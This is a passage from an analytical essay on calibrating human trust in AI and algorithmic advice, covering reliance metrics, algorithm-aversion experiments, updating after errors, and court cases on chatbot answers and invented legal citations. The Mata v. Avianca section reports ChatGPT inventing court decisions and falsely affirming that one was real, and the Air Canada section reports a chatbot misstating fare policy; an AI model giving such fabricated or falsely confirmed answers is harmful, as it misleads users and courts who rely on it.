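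The review also counted how many studies used each measure. Thirteen reported over-reliance, eight under-reliance, ten RAIR and nine RSR. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight how often they switched to its answer. Five used accuracy after an initial disagreement, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of such cases where the final answer is right.

This last measure gives a more sensible result in the worked example. A person who always follows the AI scores 38/41, or 93%, and one who never follows it scores 3/41, or 7%. The measure still uses outcomes, but it combines all 41 disagreements instead of scoring the three unlucky ones separately, so the better policy gets the higher score.

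Raees and Papangelis write that people may perform better by relying on every decision of a more accurate system, but that this reliance isn't appropriate because the people are "merely complying with the system". They worry that such people will accept advice out of habit. That is a reason to check occasionally whether the AI has got worse. But if people can't tell good advice from bad, thinking harder about each answer won't make compliance less sensible.

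Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) state the outcome standard explicitly when they write that, to complement an AI, people need to follow its recommendations "if and only if these recommendations are correct". This describes the best possible result and could also serve as a target for designers. But a person could fall short of it without making an avoidable mistake.

### A trivia tournament

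In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams alongside 16 AI agents. On some questions, the human players agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AIs with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The researchers conclude that teams "miscalibrate trust", because they did not adopt correct suggestions in 3.9% of opportunities and switched from correct answers to wrong suggestions in 1.7%.

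These grades are based on outcomes, and it is unclear how many of the errors the teams could have avoided. When the humans and an AI disagreed, using the AI's stated confidence to choose between them was barely better than chance. But the teams had other information, and explanations that cited specific clues from the question made them 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer, so they could recognise some of the good advice.

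Teams missed far more of the right suggestions (64.5%) when one of the two AIs agreed with their wrong answer. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. But a team often has good reason to keep its answer when one of its two advisers agrees, and the same habit would keep it from abandoning a right answer. To show bias, one would have to compare how often teams kept such answers with how often those answers were right.

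On other questions, any player could interrupt to answer, and a team could mute an AI that kept interrupting with wrong answers. Gor and colleagues compared the teams with an imaginary one that knew all the questions and the AIs' behaviour in advance, which they acknowledge no real team could match. The teams made 73% of their muting decisions later than the ideal moment, which the researchers count as over-reliance. But a team that knows nothing about an AI has no reason to mute it until it makes some errors, so even a perfect learner would often be late. The teams still captured 79% of the points that muting could have gained them, and eight of the nine earned more than they would have by leaving their AIs active throughout.

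### High trust after a missed error

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) define trust as miscalibrated when a person misses an error in an AI's reasoning. They showed each of 800 people one example, made up of an image, a description of a moral situation and an AI's verdict with its reasoning. In many cases they had altered sound reasoning by leaving out a step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

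In one study, trust counts as miscalibrated when people agree with flawed reasoning and trust it because they did not notice the flaw. The researchers measure this by how often people both miss an error and rely heavily on the reasoning.

| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
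| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

This is fairer than grading people by whether the verdict was right, because they could find at least some of the flaws by reading carefully. But it still treats someone who read carefully and overlooked a flaw the same as someone who hardly read at all.

High trust after a missed error may also fit the evidence. Suppose one explanation in ten has a missing step and the rest are sound. If a reader with the detection rates in the table finds no error, they should put the chance of a missing step at about 7%. If that is low enough for the stakes, the reader can reasonably trust the explanation, even in the few cases where a step is missing. Whether the reader trusts the system too much depends on how often its reasoning is sound, and someone who has seen only one example has no track record to judge by.

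The experiment has better evidence of a fault in how people read. Park and colleagues randomly varied how confident the reasoning sounded, so its tone was unrelated to whether it contained a flaw. People were still less likely to report errors when it sounded confident, though their trust hardly changed. Irrelevant information made them less watchful, and we can criticise that without looking at how any single judgement turned out.

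### What outcome grades can measure

The best defence of outcome grading is that luck matters less over many trials. No one can avoid following some wrong advice, but if it looks different from right advice, people who notice the difference will follow wrong advice less often.

RAIR and RSR can show this if researchers add them together. Someone who follows the AI at random has scores that add up to 1 on average, however often they follow it. A sum above 1 means the person accepts right advice more often than wrong advice. The person who overrides the AI on the four unusual questions has an RAIR of 37/38 and an RSR of 3/3, which add up to 1.97. One of those four overrides counts as under-reliance, because the AI happened to be right, but it barely affects the total.

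Looking at only one score can mislead. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people who saw explanations with examples had a higher RAIR than people who saw explanations listing the features behind the AI's answer. They also had a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation, meaning they gave up more of their right answers. At least part of the effect was that they followed the AI more, whether it was right or wrong.

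A combined score for appropriate reliance can rise without people getting better at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). If an AI is right more often than it is wrong, people can raise their overall score just by following it more. The paper warns against taking the improvement as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

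In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) found a larger difference in discrimination. They asked 46 people to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart with advice from two AI models. One was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease, and the other mostly on dengue cases. With the balanced model, the average RAIR was 0.55 and the average RSR was 0.58, for a sum of 1.13. With the unbalanced model, the averages were 0.12 and 0.75, for a sum of 0.87.

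Von Felten and colleagues suggest that some people noticed the second model's bias and stopped relying on it, even when it was right. Despite the high RSR, people on average did worse than if they had followed the advice at random. They gave up a right answer in 25% of the cases where the advice was wrong, and adopted right advice in only 12% of the cases where they had started out wrong.

But a low sum doesn't prove that someone judged badly. The person may have ignored a useful sign, or there may have been no sign to notice. Researchers can distinguish these cases by planting a sign themselves, as Park and colleagues did with contradictions, or by estimating how well a rational person could have done with the same information, as Guo and colleagues propose.

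These experiments also need plenty of wrong advice. In the worked example, the person is right and the AI wrong in three cases out of 100, so a set of 16 questions would include such a case only about 40% of the time, and RSR would be almost impossible to measure. Researchers therefore often choose cases that the AI gets wrong. The AI in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment was 86% accurate overall, but each participant saw eight reviews it had classified correctly and eight it had misclassified. Von Felten and colleagues also showed people equal numbers of right and wrong answers, although their models were right 82% and 73% of the time on test data.

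This is a reasonable test of whether people can tell right advice from wrong, but a poor test of whether they trust the AI too much. A participant who somehow knew that the AI was 86% accurate, and that people get only about 55% of such reviews right, would have had good reason to follow it every time. They would then have judged eight of the 16 reviews correctly, and would have been counted as over-relying on the AI whenever their own first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Their estimate of the AI's accuracy would have been correct for hotel reviews in general but wrong for this set, which the researchers chose knowing where the AI had failed. Under Dawid's rule, a critic may not test a weather forecaster on days chosen in this way.

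## Forecasters who abandon an algorithm after it errs

A person who has followed wrong advice often has to decide soon afterwards whether to use the same adviser again. Because they now know about the error, deciding differently need not mean that their first decision was a mistake. If a tool is right 95 times in 100, following it was sensible even on the day it failed. Whether to follow it the next day depends on how much the failure should lower that estimate of its accuracy.

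Many people act as if trust in an algorithm should fall sharply after it errs. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people chose between an algorithm's forecasts and a human's. Those who had watched the algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even though it forecast better than people did.

### Betting on a model or on oneself

The 361 participants in Study 1 played business school admissions officers. They read about past applicants' test scores, interviews and work experience, and predicted each applicant's success as a percentile among classmates. The researchers told them that analysts had built a statistical model to make the same predictions from the same information. Each participant then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants. Each forecast within five percentiles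 of the actual result earned $1.

Before choosing, three of the four groups practiced on 15 applicants and learned the true result each time. One group made forecasts, another saw the model's forecasts, and a third did both. The fourth group had no practice. In Study 3b, 1,036 people online instead predicted where American states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. They had facts such as each state's population rank and number of major airports.

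| Practice before choosing | Chose the model, business-school task | Chose the model, airline task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59 of 91 (65%) | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Made own forecasts | 57 of 90 (63%) | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| Watched the model | 23 of 90 (26%) | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 106 of 255 (42%) |

The model made smaller errors than people did. On the business-school task, the model missed by 23 percentiles on average and people missed by 27. On the airline task, the model missed by 4.4 places and people by 8.3. Across the five studies, 83% of those who watched both forecasters saw the model do better.

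In Study 4, people chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's, and those who had watched the model forecast were again less likely to choose it, so pride in one's own forecasts can't be the whole explanation.

Dietvorst and colleagues ran Study 3b as a replication because some of their earlier, similar studies had given weaker results, and they wanted to rule out chance. The effect appeared again, but watching the model lowered the share of participants choosing it by about 15 percentage points, compared with 40 in Study 1. Two online tutorials, *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings*, reanalyzed the published data from Studies 1 and 3b and got matching results, which confirms the calculations but adds no new participants.

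Most people with no practice chose the model, so they had no general dislike of algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. They note that the influential evidence against this comes from people who had seen an algorithm err.

### Better estimates and worse choices

Watching the model err made people's opinion of it more accurate. In the airline study, the researchers asked how many of the 50 states each forecaster would rank exactly right.

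| Forecaster | Expected with no practice | Expected after watching that forecaster alone | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 30.4 | 15.2 | 6.0 |
| Participant | 16.7 | 8.4 | 2.2 |

People with no practice trusted the model far too much, and seeing its errors brought their trust closer to its actual performance. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human. The participants' general confidence ratings support this: watching the model significantly lowered confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while watching the human lowered confidence in the human in only one. But in the table, people's expectations of both roughly halved, and their expectations of the model fell by more states because they had started higher.

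The clearest fault was in how people used these estimates. Those who had watched both forecasters expected the model to get 15.8 states exactly right and themselves 8.6, yet 58% of them bet on themselves. Although they had good reason to expect less of the model than before, they had no reason to switch to a forecaster they thought was worse. Their choice should have depended on how the two compared, as with the rival election forecasts of 2016.

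The people who watched only the model in the business-school task are easier to excuse, because relying on their own forecasts made sense given what they believed. Afterwards, they estimated that the model's forecasts fell within five percentiles of the truth 28% of the time and that their own did so 33% of the time. Judging from the average bonuses, the true figures were about 18% and 14%. These people had seen the model's errors but had received no feedback on their own forecasts, so nothing had corrected their overestimate of their own accuracy.

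Some people may prefer human forecasters because their accuracy varies more. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes later research by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, which suggests that people accept a greater risk of very bad forecasts for a better chance of very good ones. This explanation doesn't fit the airline results well, because every group thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast.

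### How far one error should move an estimate

Suppose a user knows only that a tool has given r right answers and w wrong ones. The natural estimate of its reliability is r/(r + w), and one more error lowers this to r/(r + w + 1).

| Record | Estimate | After one more error | After one more success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 right, 5 wrong | 95% | 94.1% | 95.05% |
| 9 right, 1 wrong | 90% | 81.8% | 90.9% |

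These figures give no weight to the user's prior, the opinion held before seeing the record. A user could instead start by treating every reliability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary error to the record. The error then moves the estimate from 94.1% to 93.2% with the long record, and from 83.3% to 76.9% with the short one. The choice of prior matters much more when the record is short.

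The same error can therefore change one user's next decision but not another's. Suppose a right answer gains 10 and a wrong one loses 50, so Coleman's rule requires a reliability above 83.3%. With the weightless prior, both users should follow the tool before the error. Afterwards, only the user with the long record should keep following it.

An error should also move the estimate further than a success. If the current estimate is p and rests on n answers, an error lowers it by p/(n + 1) and a success raises it by (1 − p)/(n + 1). When p is 95%, an error moves the estimate 19 times as far as a success. If the estimate is right, successes are also 19 times as common, so the movements cancel out on average. Someone who reacts much more strongly to an error than to a success may therefore be updating correctly.

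Suppose a user is unsure whether a tool is 95% or 80% reliable, and starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of 95%. An error is four times as probable with the worse tool (20% against 5%), so one error raises the chance that the user has the worse tool from 10% to about 31%. A success is only about 1.19 times as probable with the better tool (95% against 80%), so it takes about eight successes to offset one error.

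If a wrong answer loses 100 instead of 50, relying on the tool is worthwhile only if it is right more than 90.9% of the time. The error lowers this user's overall estimate of the tool's accuracy from 93.5% to 90.4%, so the user should stop relying on the tool but keep watching it. Two successes would raise the estimate to 91.4%, enough to start relying on it again.

### Trust after each answer

These calculations use whether the tool was right and ignore how things turned out for the user. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, illustrate the difference with two medically identical patients, Mark and Brian. A computer system wrongly tells both that they are at very low risk of colon cancer and don't need a colonoscopy. Mark has one anyway, and doctors find and remove cancerous polyps. Brian can't afford one and develops cancer. The system made the same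 mistake about both men, so it should lose the same amount of trust. Brian's illness would be a reason to rely on the system less only if the illness showed that a wrong answer does more harm than people had thought.

Yang and colleagues tested how people react to an automated aid. They showed 75 people a series of pictures, then asked them in each of 40 trials which of two pictures they had seen before. Each time, the person chose a picture, saw the aid's recommendation, chose again and learned whether the final answer was right. The person then rated their trust in the aid, and the researchers converted the rating to a scale from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

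| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |

When people started with the right answer and received wrong advice, they lost 1.3 points more trust if their final answer was wrong than if it was right, a statistically significant difference that Yang and colleagues call outcome bias. When people started with a wrong answer and received right advice, whether their final answer was right made no significant difference. Trust depended much more on whether the advice was right. Among people whose first and final answers were both wrong, the change in trust differed by 5.8 points between those who received right advice and those who received wrong advice.

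Even the 1.3 points may not be due to the result alone. The researchers controlled how reliable the aid was, but the final answer depended on whether the person followed it. People may have followed wrong advice when they trusted the aid more, so their trust would have had further to fall. Baron and Hershey's evidence of outcome bias is stronger because they assigned an ending to each version of their heart operation scenario.

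Yang and colleagues also found that errors lowered trust about three times as far as successes raised it, a pattern Yang had called "negativity bias" in earlier work. However, an error should lower the estimate of an aid's reliability four times as far as a success raises it if the aid is right 80% of the time, and 2.3 times as far if it is right 70% of the time. The asymmetry was therefore reasonable for aids like these. Trust also ended up higher for the more reliable aids, averaging 57 for the 70% aid, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid after the last trial.

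### Errors that should count for more

One error in a long record usually deserves little weight, but it deserves much more if the user had thought that kind of error practically impossible. Suppose someone uses a language model to find references. They are 98% sure that it invents one only once in 100,000 answers, and allow a 2% chance that it does so once in 50. An invented reference is 2,000 times as probable at the higher rate, so finding one should raise their probability for that rate from 2% to about 98%. They should also doubt the model's earlier references, which they had no reason to check.

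*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked people how false statements from language models had affected their trust. About half (49%) reported no change, 20% a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. Some of those with a significant loss hadn't known that the models make things up, and probably lost their trust when they saw an example in the survey. One wrote that "every answer AI has ever given me" now made them feel insecure. People whose trust didn't change may have been ignoring the evidence or may already have allowed for such errors, and we can't tell which from their answers alone.

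An error should also count for more if it may mean the system has changed, as with the tool whose sensor might be broken. In John Lee and Neville Moray's 1992 experiment, which Yang's paper describes, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant whose pump failed on trials 26 and 40. Their trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each failure. This wasn't necessarily an overreaction, because the pump may have been wearing out.

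If a system has changed, its old record is weaker evidence about how it performs now. Suppose the maker updates the tool that got 95 of 100 answers right, and the user gives the old record only as much weight as ten answers. The estimate of its accuracy is still 95%, but one error now lowers it to 86.4%.

Other errors should count for less because the user may have caused them. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a prototype that estimates, during a conversation, how trustworthy a chatbot is and how much its user trusts it. Their method treats some evidence as uncertain, such as an incomplete answer that could be due to either the system or an incomplete request.

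It is less clear how much weight to give a failure at something easy. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool failed at one, three or five of them, and the failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. The researchers expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more because they are more surprising. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, knowing that a successful diagram would earn 50 cents. They bid an average of 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones. The difference was not significant.

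Abandoning the algorithm may have been sensible. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept a tool with strange weaknesses if they know where it is weak. For example, people trust a calculator's arithmetic even though it can't hold a conversation.

Bids fell as errors increased, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate, and cared only about average earnings, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Four extra errors lowered the average bid by only 6 cents, when the record alone would justify a drop of 20. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so they may also have bid low because they doubted their own ability, and cautious people bid less for any gamble. Still, these results don't suggest that people punish each error too heavily, since bids were furthest below what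 the tool's record justified when it had made only one error.

### Learning without being told the answer

People need to know that a system erred before they can adjust their trust in response. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people answered questions, discussed them with a language model and then gave updated answers, over five conversations. When they learned after each conversation whether their updated answers were correct, people whose model had been helpful relied on it more than people whose model had been unhelpful. Without that feedback, an unhelpful record didn't significantly reduce reliance.

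Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, had 418 people in the UK judge an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. The researchers expected trust to become better calibrated with experience, but it did not. Participants did not know the true diagnoses, so they could not directly check which of the AI's assessments were wrong. Telling people beforehand about the system's limitations affected how well their case-by-case judgements matched its performance. Showing them that rotating or blurring an image of the same lesion could change the result helped.

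*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses "algorithm aversion" more broadly, for any failure to follow correct advice, even if the person hasn't seen the algorithm err. About 45% of responses met this definition, both at the United States Military Academy and among the general public, and in both groups this was more common than following wrong advice. The definition judges under-reliance by outcome, an approach Fok and Weld criticised. The findings show that people often reject correct advice, but not that a past error made them do so.

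### How a reaction to an error can miscalibrate trust

Ding and colleagues measure miscalibration as the gap between the user's estimated trust and the system's estimated trustworthiness. An error can leave trust too high or too low, even if there was no gap before.

If following the tool gains 10 when it is right and loses 100 when it is wrong, the user with the long record still gains about 3.5 per use on average after one more error. If they decide that the tool is now only 80% reliable and abandon it, they trust it too little and give up that gain. The user who is unsure whether the tool is 95% or 80% reliable can trust it too much. If they dismiss the error as a fluke and keep following the tool as if it were 93.5% reliable, when the evidence now supports 90.4%, they lose about 0.6 per use on average.

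Both users' trust could have been well calibrated when they followed the wrong answer. It became miscalibrated afterwards, so their reaction is not evidence against the original decision.

Trust can also recover without good reason. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people worked with a robot that delivered construction materials. Average trust was 76.5 after the robot succeeded and 57.0 after it failed, then rose to 65.6 when it displayed a sad face and apologised. The apology gave people no evidence that the next delivery would go better, so it would have improved their calibration only if the failure had made them trust the robot too little.

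Ding and colleagues concluded from tests of their prototype that a system for detecting miscalibration should look at the evidence behind each estimate. Comparing the estimates alone can miss differences in that evidence. For example, two users may both be 95% confident, one after seeing 20 answers and the other after seeing 2,000. The next error should lower the first user's confidence much more.

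Experience also corrects too much trust more easily than too little. Someone who keeps relying on a poor tool can learn from its further errors if they find out about them, but someone who abandons a good tool may never see the eight successes that would undo one error. Dietvorst's participants saw the model's paid forecasts even if they had bet on themselves, but they got no feedback on who was right while they were forecasting. They could therefore see that the model disagreed with them without learning that it was usually closer to the truth.

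## A passenger who believed an airline's chatbot

People who lose money by following a wrong answer may sue to recover it, and the court has to decide whether they were entitled to rely on that answer. In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided such a case about a chatbot on Air Canada's website.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked the chatbot about the airline's reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of their ticket's issue date. But the words "bereavement fares" in its reply linked to a page where the airline stated that the policy did not cover requests made after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back and applied for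 a partial refund on 17 November. The following February, the airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but it and Moffatt could not agree on a refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) treated this as a claim for negligent misrepresentation, which requires the passenger to prove five things.

| What the passenger must prove | What it depends on | What the tribunal found |
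|---|---|---|
| The airline owed a duty of care | Their relationship | It did, as a company serving a customer |
| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The output | The chatbot contradicted the airline's policy |
| The airline made the statement negligently | The airline's process | It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
| The passenger reasonably relied on the statement | The passenger's process | Moffatt had no reason to doubt it |
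| The reliance caused a loss | The result | Moffatt paid $650.88 too much |

The test combines process evaluation with outcome evaluation. A passenger who relied on the chatbot carelessly would lose the claim no matter how wrong its answer was, and one who relied on it as sensibly as Moffatt but received a refund would have nothing to claim.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website. Air Canada had to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

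### Who should have checked

Air Canada also said that Moffatt could have found the right information on the linked page. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

The rule for when to check a tool is less favourable to Moffatt. If a minute spent reading the linked page is worth $1 and an error would cost the passenger $650, the passenger should read the page unless the chance of an error is below about one in 650, and few people would be that sure of a chatbot.

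But this calculation only works if the passenger thinks of the linked page as a check. Someone who takes the chatbot's answer and the page as statements by the same company has little reason to expect them to differ, and wouldn't know which to believe if they did. The calculation also leaves out the airline, which could have prevented the error at lower cost. If 10,000 passengers each spend $1 worth of time checking, that adds up to $10,000, while the airline can compare the chatbot's answer with its policy once. Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar, argued that the law should often place a loss on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost.

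Neither side told the tribunal how often the chatbot was right, so nobody knows whether Moffatt's trust in it was calibrated. The tribunal could still find that Moffatt had relied on the chatbot reasonably, because reasonableness depended on what an ordinary customer could see.

The finding that Air Canada was negligent is weaker. A thoroughly tested chatbot can still give a wrong answer, and the decision mentions no evidence about how Air Canada had tested this one. Rivers relied mainly on the contradiction and the airline's failure to explain it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list of lawyers, Hedley (2024) cautioned that the ruling was "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis.

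### Citations that did not exist

Lawyers who rely on a chatbot get less sympathy, because they have a professional duty to check. In the first well-known case, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart had struck his knee. His lawyer Steven Schwartz researched a brief with ChatGPT, which invented several court decisions. Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in the federal court hearing the case.

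In *Mata v. Avianca*, Castel (2023) imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool. But under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a court filing certifies that they believe its legal claims have a proper basis, and that this belief was "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Castel cited earlier rulings that an incorrect statement of law does not by itself break this rule.

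LoDuca had trusted a person, his colleague Schwartz. They had worked together for more than 25 years, and LoDuca believed Schwartz's work would be reliable. But the brief concerned an international treaty on air travel and federal bankruptcy law, and LoDuca knew Schwartz had no experience with either. In Lee and See's terms, LoDuca's trust lacked functional specificity. He also read none of the cases he cited, which Castel considered bad faith because LoDuca had made no inquiry at all.

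Castel contrasted him with a young lawyer in an earlier case, who had also signed something false, a complaint stating that the client owned shares in a company. Both lawyers had trusted somebody, but only the young lawyer had good grounds. The young lawyer had relied on the client's signed statement, a partner's conversations with the client and the firm's own files, and had no reason to suspect any of them. The court imposed no sanction in that case.

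Schwartz testified that he had searched for one of the decisions and could not find it. He had assumed that ChatGPT "could not possibly be fabricating cases". He also asked ChatGPT whether the decision was real, and it replied that it was. That was a poor check, because a tool that invents a case can also wrongly confirm that the case is real.

Schwartz and LoDuca's conduct after the error counted heavily against them. Avianca's lawyers reported in March 2023 that they could not find the cases, but Schwartz and LoDuca did not admit the truth until late May. Castel wrote that things would have looked quite different if the two had admitted it sooner. Their refusal to reconsider was a separate fault from their original reliance on ChatGPT.

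### What courts expect now

In 2023, some lawyers may not have known that chatbots invent cases. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), a federal appeals court ruled that if ignorance of this risk was ever an excuse, "it is certainly no longer so". A lawyer had filed a brief containing 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements, then gave evasive answers about where they came from. The court fined her $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed a lesser penalty if she had been more candid.

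Under process evaluation, a lawyer who makes the same mistake in 2026 that another made in 2023 is therefore more clearly at fault, even if the result is identical.

The Northern District of Mississippi's *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026) states the principle as a "snapshot" rule, under which a court judges whether a lawyer acted reasonably at the instant of signing. The standard is objective, so good faith is not enough. In this dispute over legal fees, lawyers on both sides had filed briefs citing cases that AI tools had invented. One lawyer on each side had drafted the briefs without checking the citations. Their local colleagues had signed the briefs without reading them and didn't know that anyone had used AI.

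One of the drafters said she had never heard that AI could invent cases, but Judge Sharion Aycock did not believe her. Two months after the hearing on those citations, the same lawyer filed two more documents in another court that cited invented authorities. The other drafter's firm required lawyers to verify the output of AI tools. According to the Mississippi Free Press' *AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge to Boot All Lawyers From Case*, the judge also found that this lawyer knew her research tool was not designed to produce Mississippi case law.

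Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case and barred the two drafters from the district for two years, as the law firm Steptoe reports in *The Weekly Inference*. She fined the two local lawyers $1,000 each, according to The Star's *Lawyers barred for AI-generated citations to fake cases* (2026). The penalties therefore depended partly on what each lawyer had done, not only on the invented citations they had all signed.

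### A duty to verify and a duty to be right

Lawyers must check their citations, but the law doesn't require them to always be right. Williams (2026) makes this distinction in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's rules on AI. The rules tell lawyers to understand a tool's limits, verify its output in proportion to the tool and the task, and review a document before signing it. Williams argues that a lawyer who signs a document takes responsibility for it but doesn't claim to have relied on the tool appropriately.

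Here is how a duty to verify treats four lawyers.

| | All citations are sound | One citation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Checked with reasonable care** | Duty met | Duty met |
| **Did not check** | Duty broken, though probably nobody notices | Duty broken, and the court may impose a penalty |

A duty to be right would depend only on the column. It would be very hard to fulfil, because reviewing a document does not reveal everything wrong with it. Williams distinguishes errors of commission, such as an invented case, from errors of omission, such as a controlling decision that the tool failed to mention. A lawyer can find an invented case by looking up every case in the brief, but would have to redo the research to find a missing one.

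For invented cases, however, the two duties almost coincide. A lawyer who looks up a case that doesn't exist will fail to find it, so its appearance in a brief is nearly conclusive evidence that nobody checked properly. The patient's death after the heart operation was much weaker evidence of a bad decision, since 8% of patients die even when the physician decides well. Courts can therefore be severe about invented cases while still judging lawyers by their process. Other mistakes deserve more caution, because a lawyer might read a real decision carefully and still misunderstand it.

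Checking a citation also costs little. If one citation in 100 is invented, and filing it leads to a $2,500 fine, it is worth spending up to $25 to look up each citation, even if the lawyer ignores the harm to clients and the court. Real tools may be much worse. Williams cites research in which commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to 17 to 33% of queries.

A California appeals court ruled in July 2026 that lawyers cannot delegate the duty to check AI-generated work, according to the Daily Journal's *Another attorney sanctioned for failing to check AI-generated work* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* reports that in another appeal, the court found a lawyer reckless because she had not checked that the cases she cited existed and supported her claims. She said she had not meant to mislead anyone, but the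 test for recklessness did not depend on her intentions.

For anything other than citations, the American Bar Association's guidance allows lawyers to verify less if earlier testing gives them a "reasonable basis for relying" on a tool. Williams doubts that lawyers have the evidence to justify this. Someone who has often used a tool to summarise short documents may start using it to draft arguments from long ones. A good record at the first task is weak evidence of how the tool will do at the second, and no one has measured its error rate on either. Williams complains that courts and bar associations make up for missing error rates with training, checklists and instructions to review everything. These procedures help, but they don't show a lawyer with limited time which parts of a document most need checking.

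Williams defines appropriate reliance as accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones, the outcome standard that Fok and Weld criticised. The legal duties Williams describes are less strict, since a lawyer may verify what can be verified, accept some remaining risk and sign. If harm follows, the lawyer may still face liability, but has not relied on the tool without review.

### Directors who rely on experts

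Company directors have even more freedom to be wrong. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, courts apply the business judgment rule, which presumes that directors who made a decision were properly informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed it served the company. Unless a shareholder can overcome this presumption, a court will not hold the directors liable for a decision that lost money. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the Delaware Supreme Court said that due care in making decisions means "process due care only".

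*Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) shows that the rule can also count against directors whose decision turned out well. The directors of Trans Union agreed to sell the company after a two-hour meeting, based on a short oral presentation. They had not read the sale agreement or obtained a proper valuation. The price was well above the shares' market price, but the court held that the directors had been grossly negligent in failing to inform themselves.

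One reason for the rule is that shareholders benefit when directors take sensible risks. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of earning $100 million and a 40% chance of losing $50 million. It earns $40 million on average, but directors who had to repay any loss themselves would refuse it.

Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law also protects directors who rely on experts. The directors must rely in good faith and reasonably believe that the matter is within the expert's competence, and they or someone acting for the company must have selected the expert with reasonable care. A board that meets these conditions is protected even if it follows a mistaken valuation, but a board that asks a specialist in house prices to value an oil company is not protected even if the valuation is correct.

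These conditions answer Harvey James's complaint that Coleman's model takes the probability of success as given. A director needs a good reason to think the expert is reliable on this kind of question. LoDuca could not have met that standard when he relied on Schwartz.

How the section applies to AI is less clear. It covers reports from the company's officers and employees and from any other "person" with suitable expertise, and "person" does not obviously include software. A director who relies on an officer's report might be protected even if the officer used an AI tool to prepare it, as long as the director had no reason to distrust the report.

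### Paying without being at fault

Strict liability makes someone pay for harm whether or not they were careless. A classic case is *Rylands v Fletcher*, which the House of Lords decided in 1868. A mill owner had a reservoir built on his land, and water escaped through old mine workings into a neighbour's coal mine. He had not been negligent himself, but he had to pay for the damage. American courts apply strict liability to activities such as blasting with explosives.

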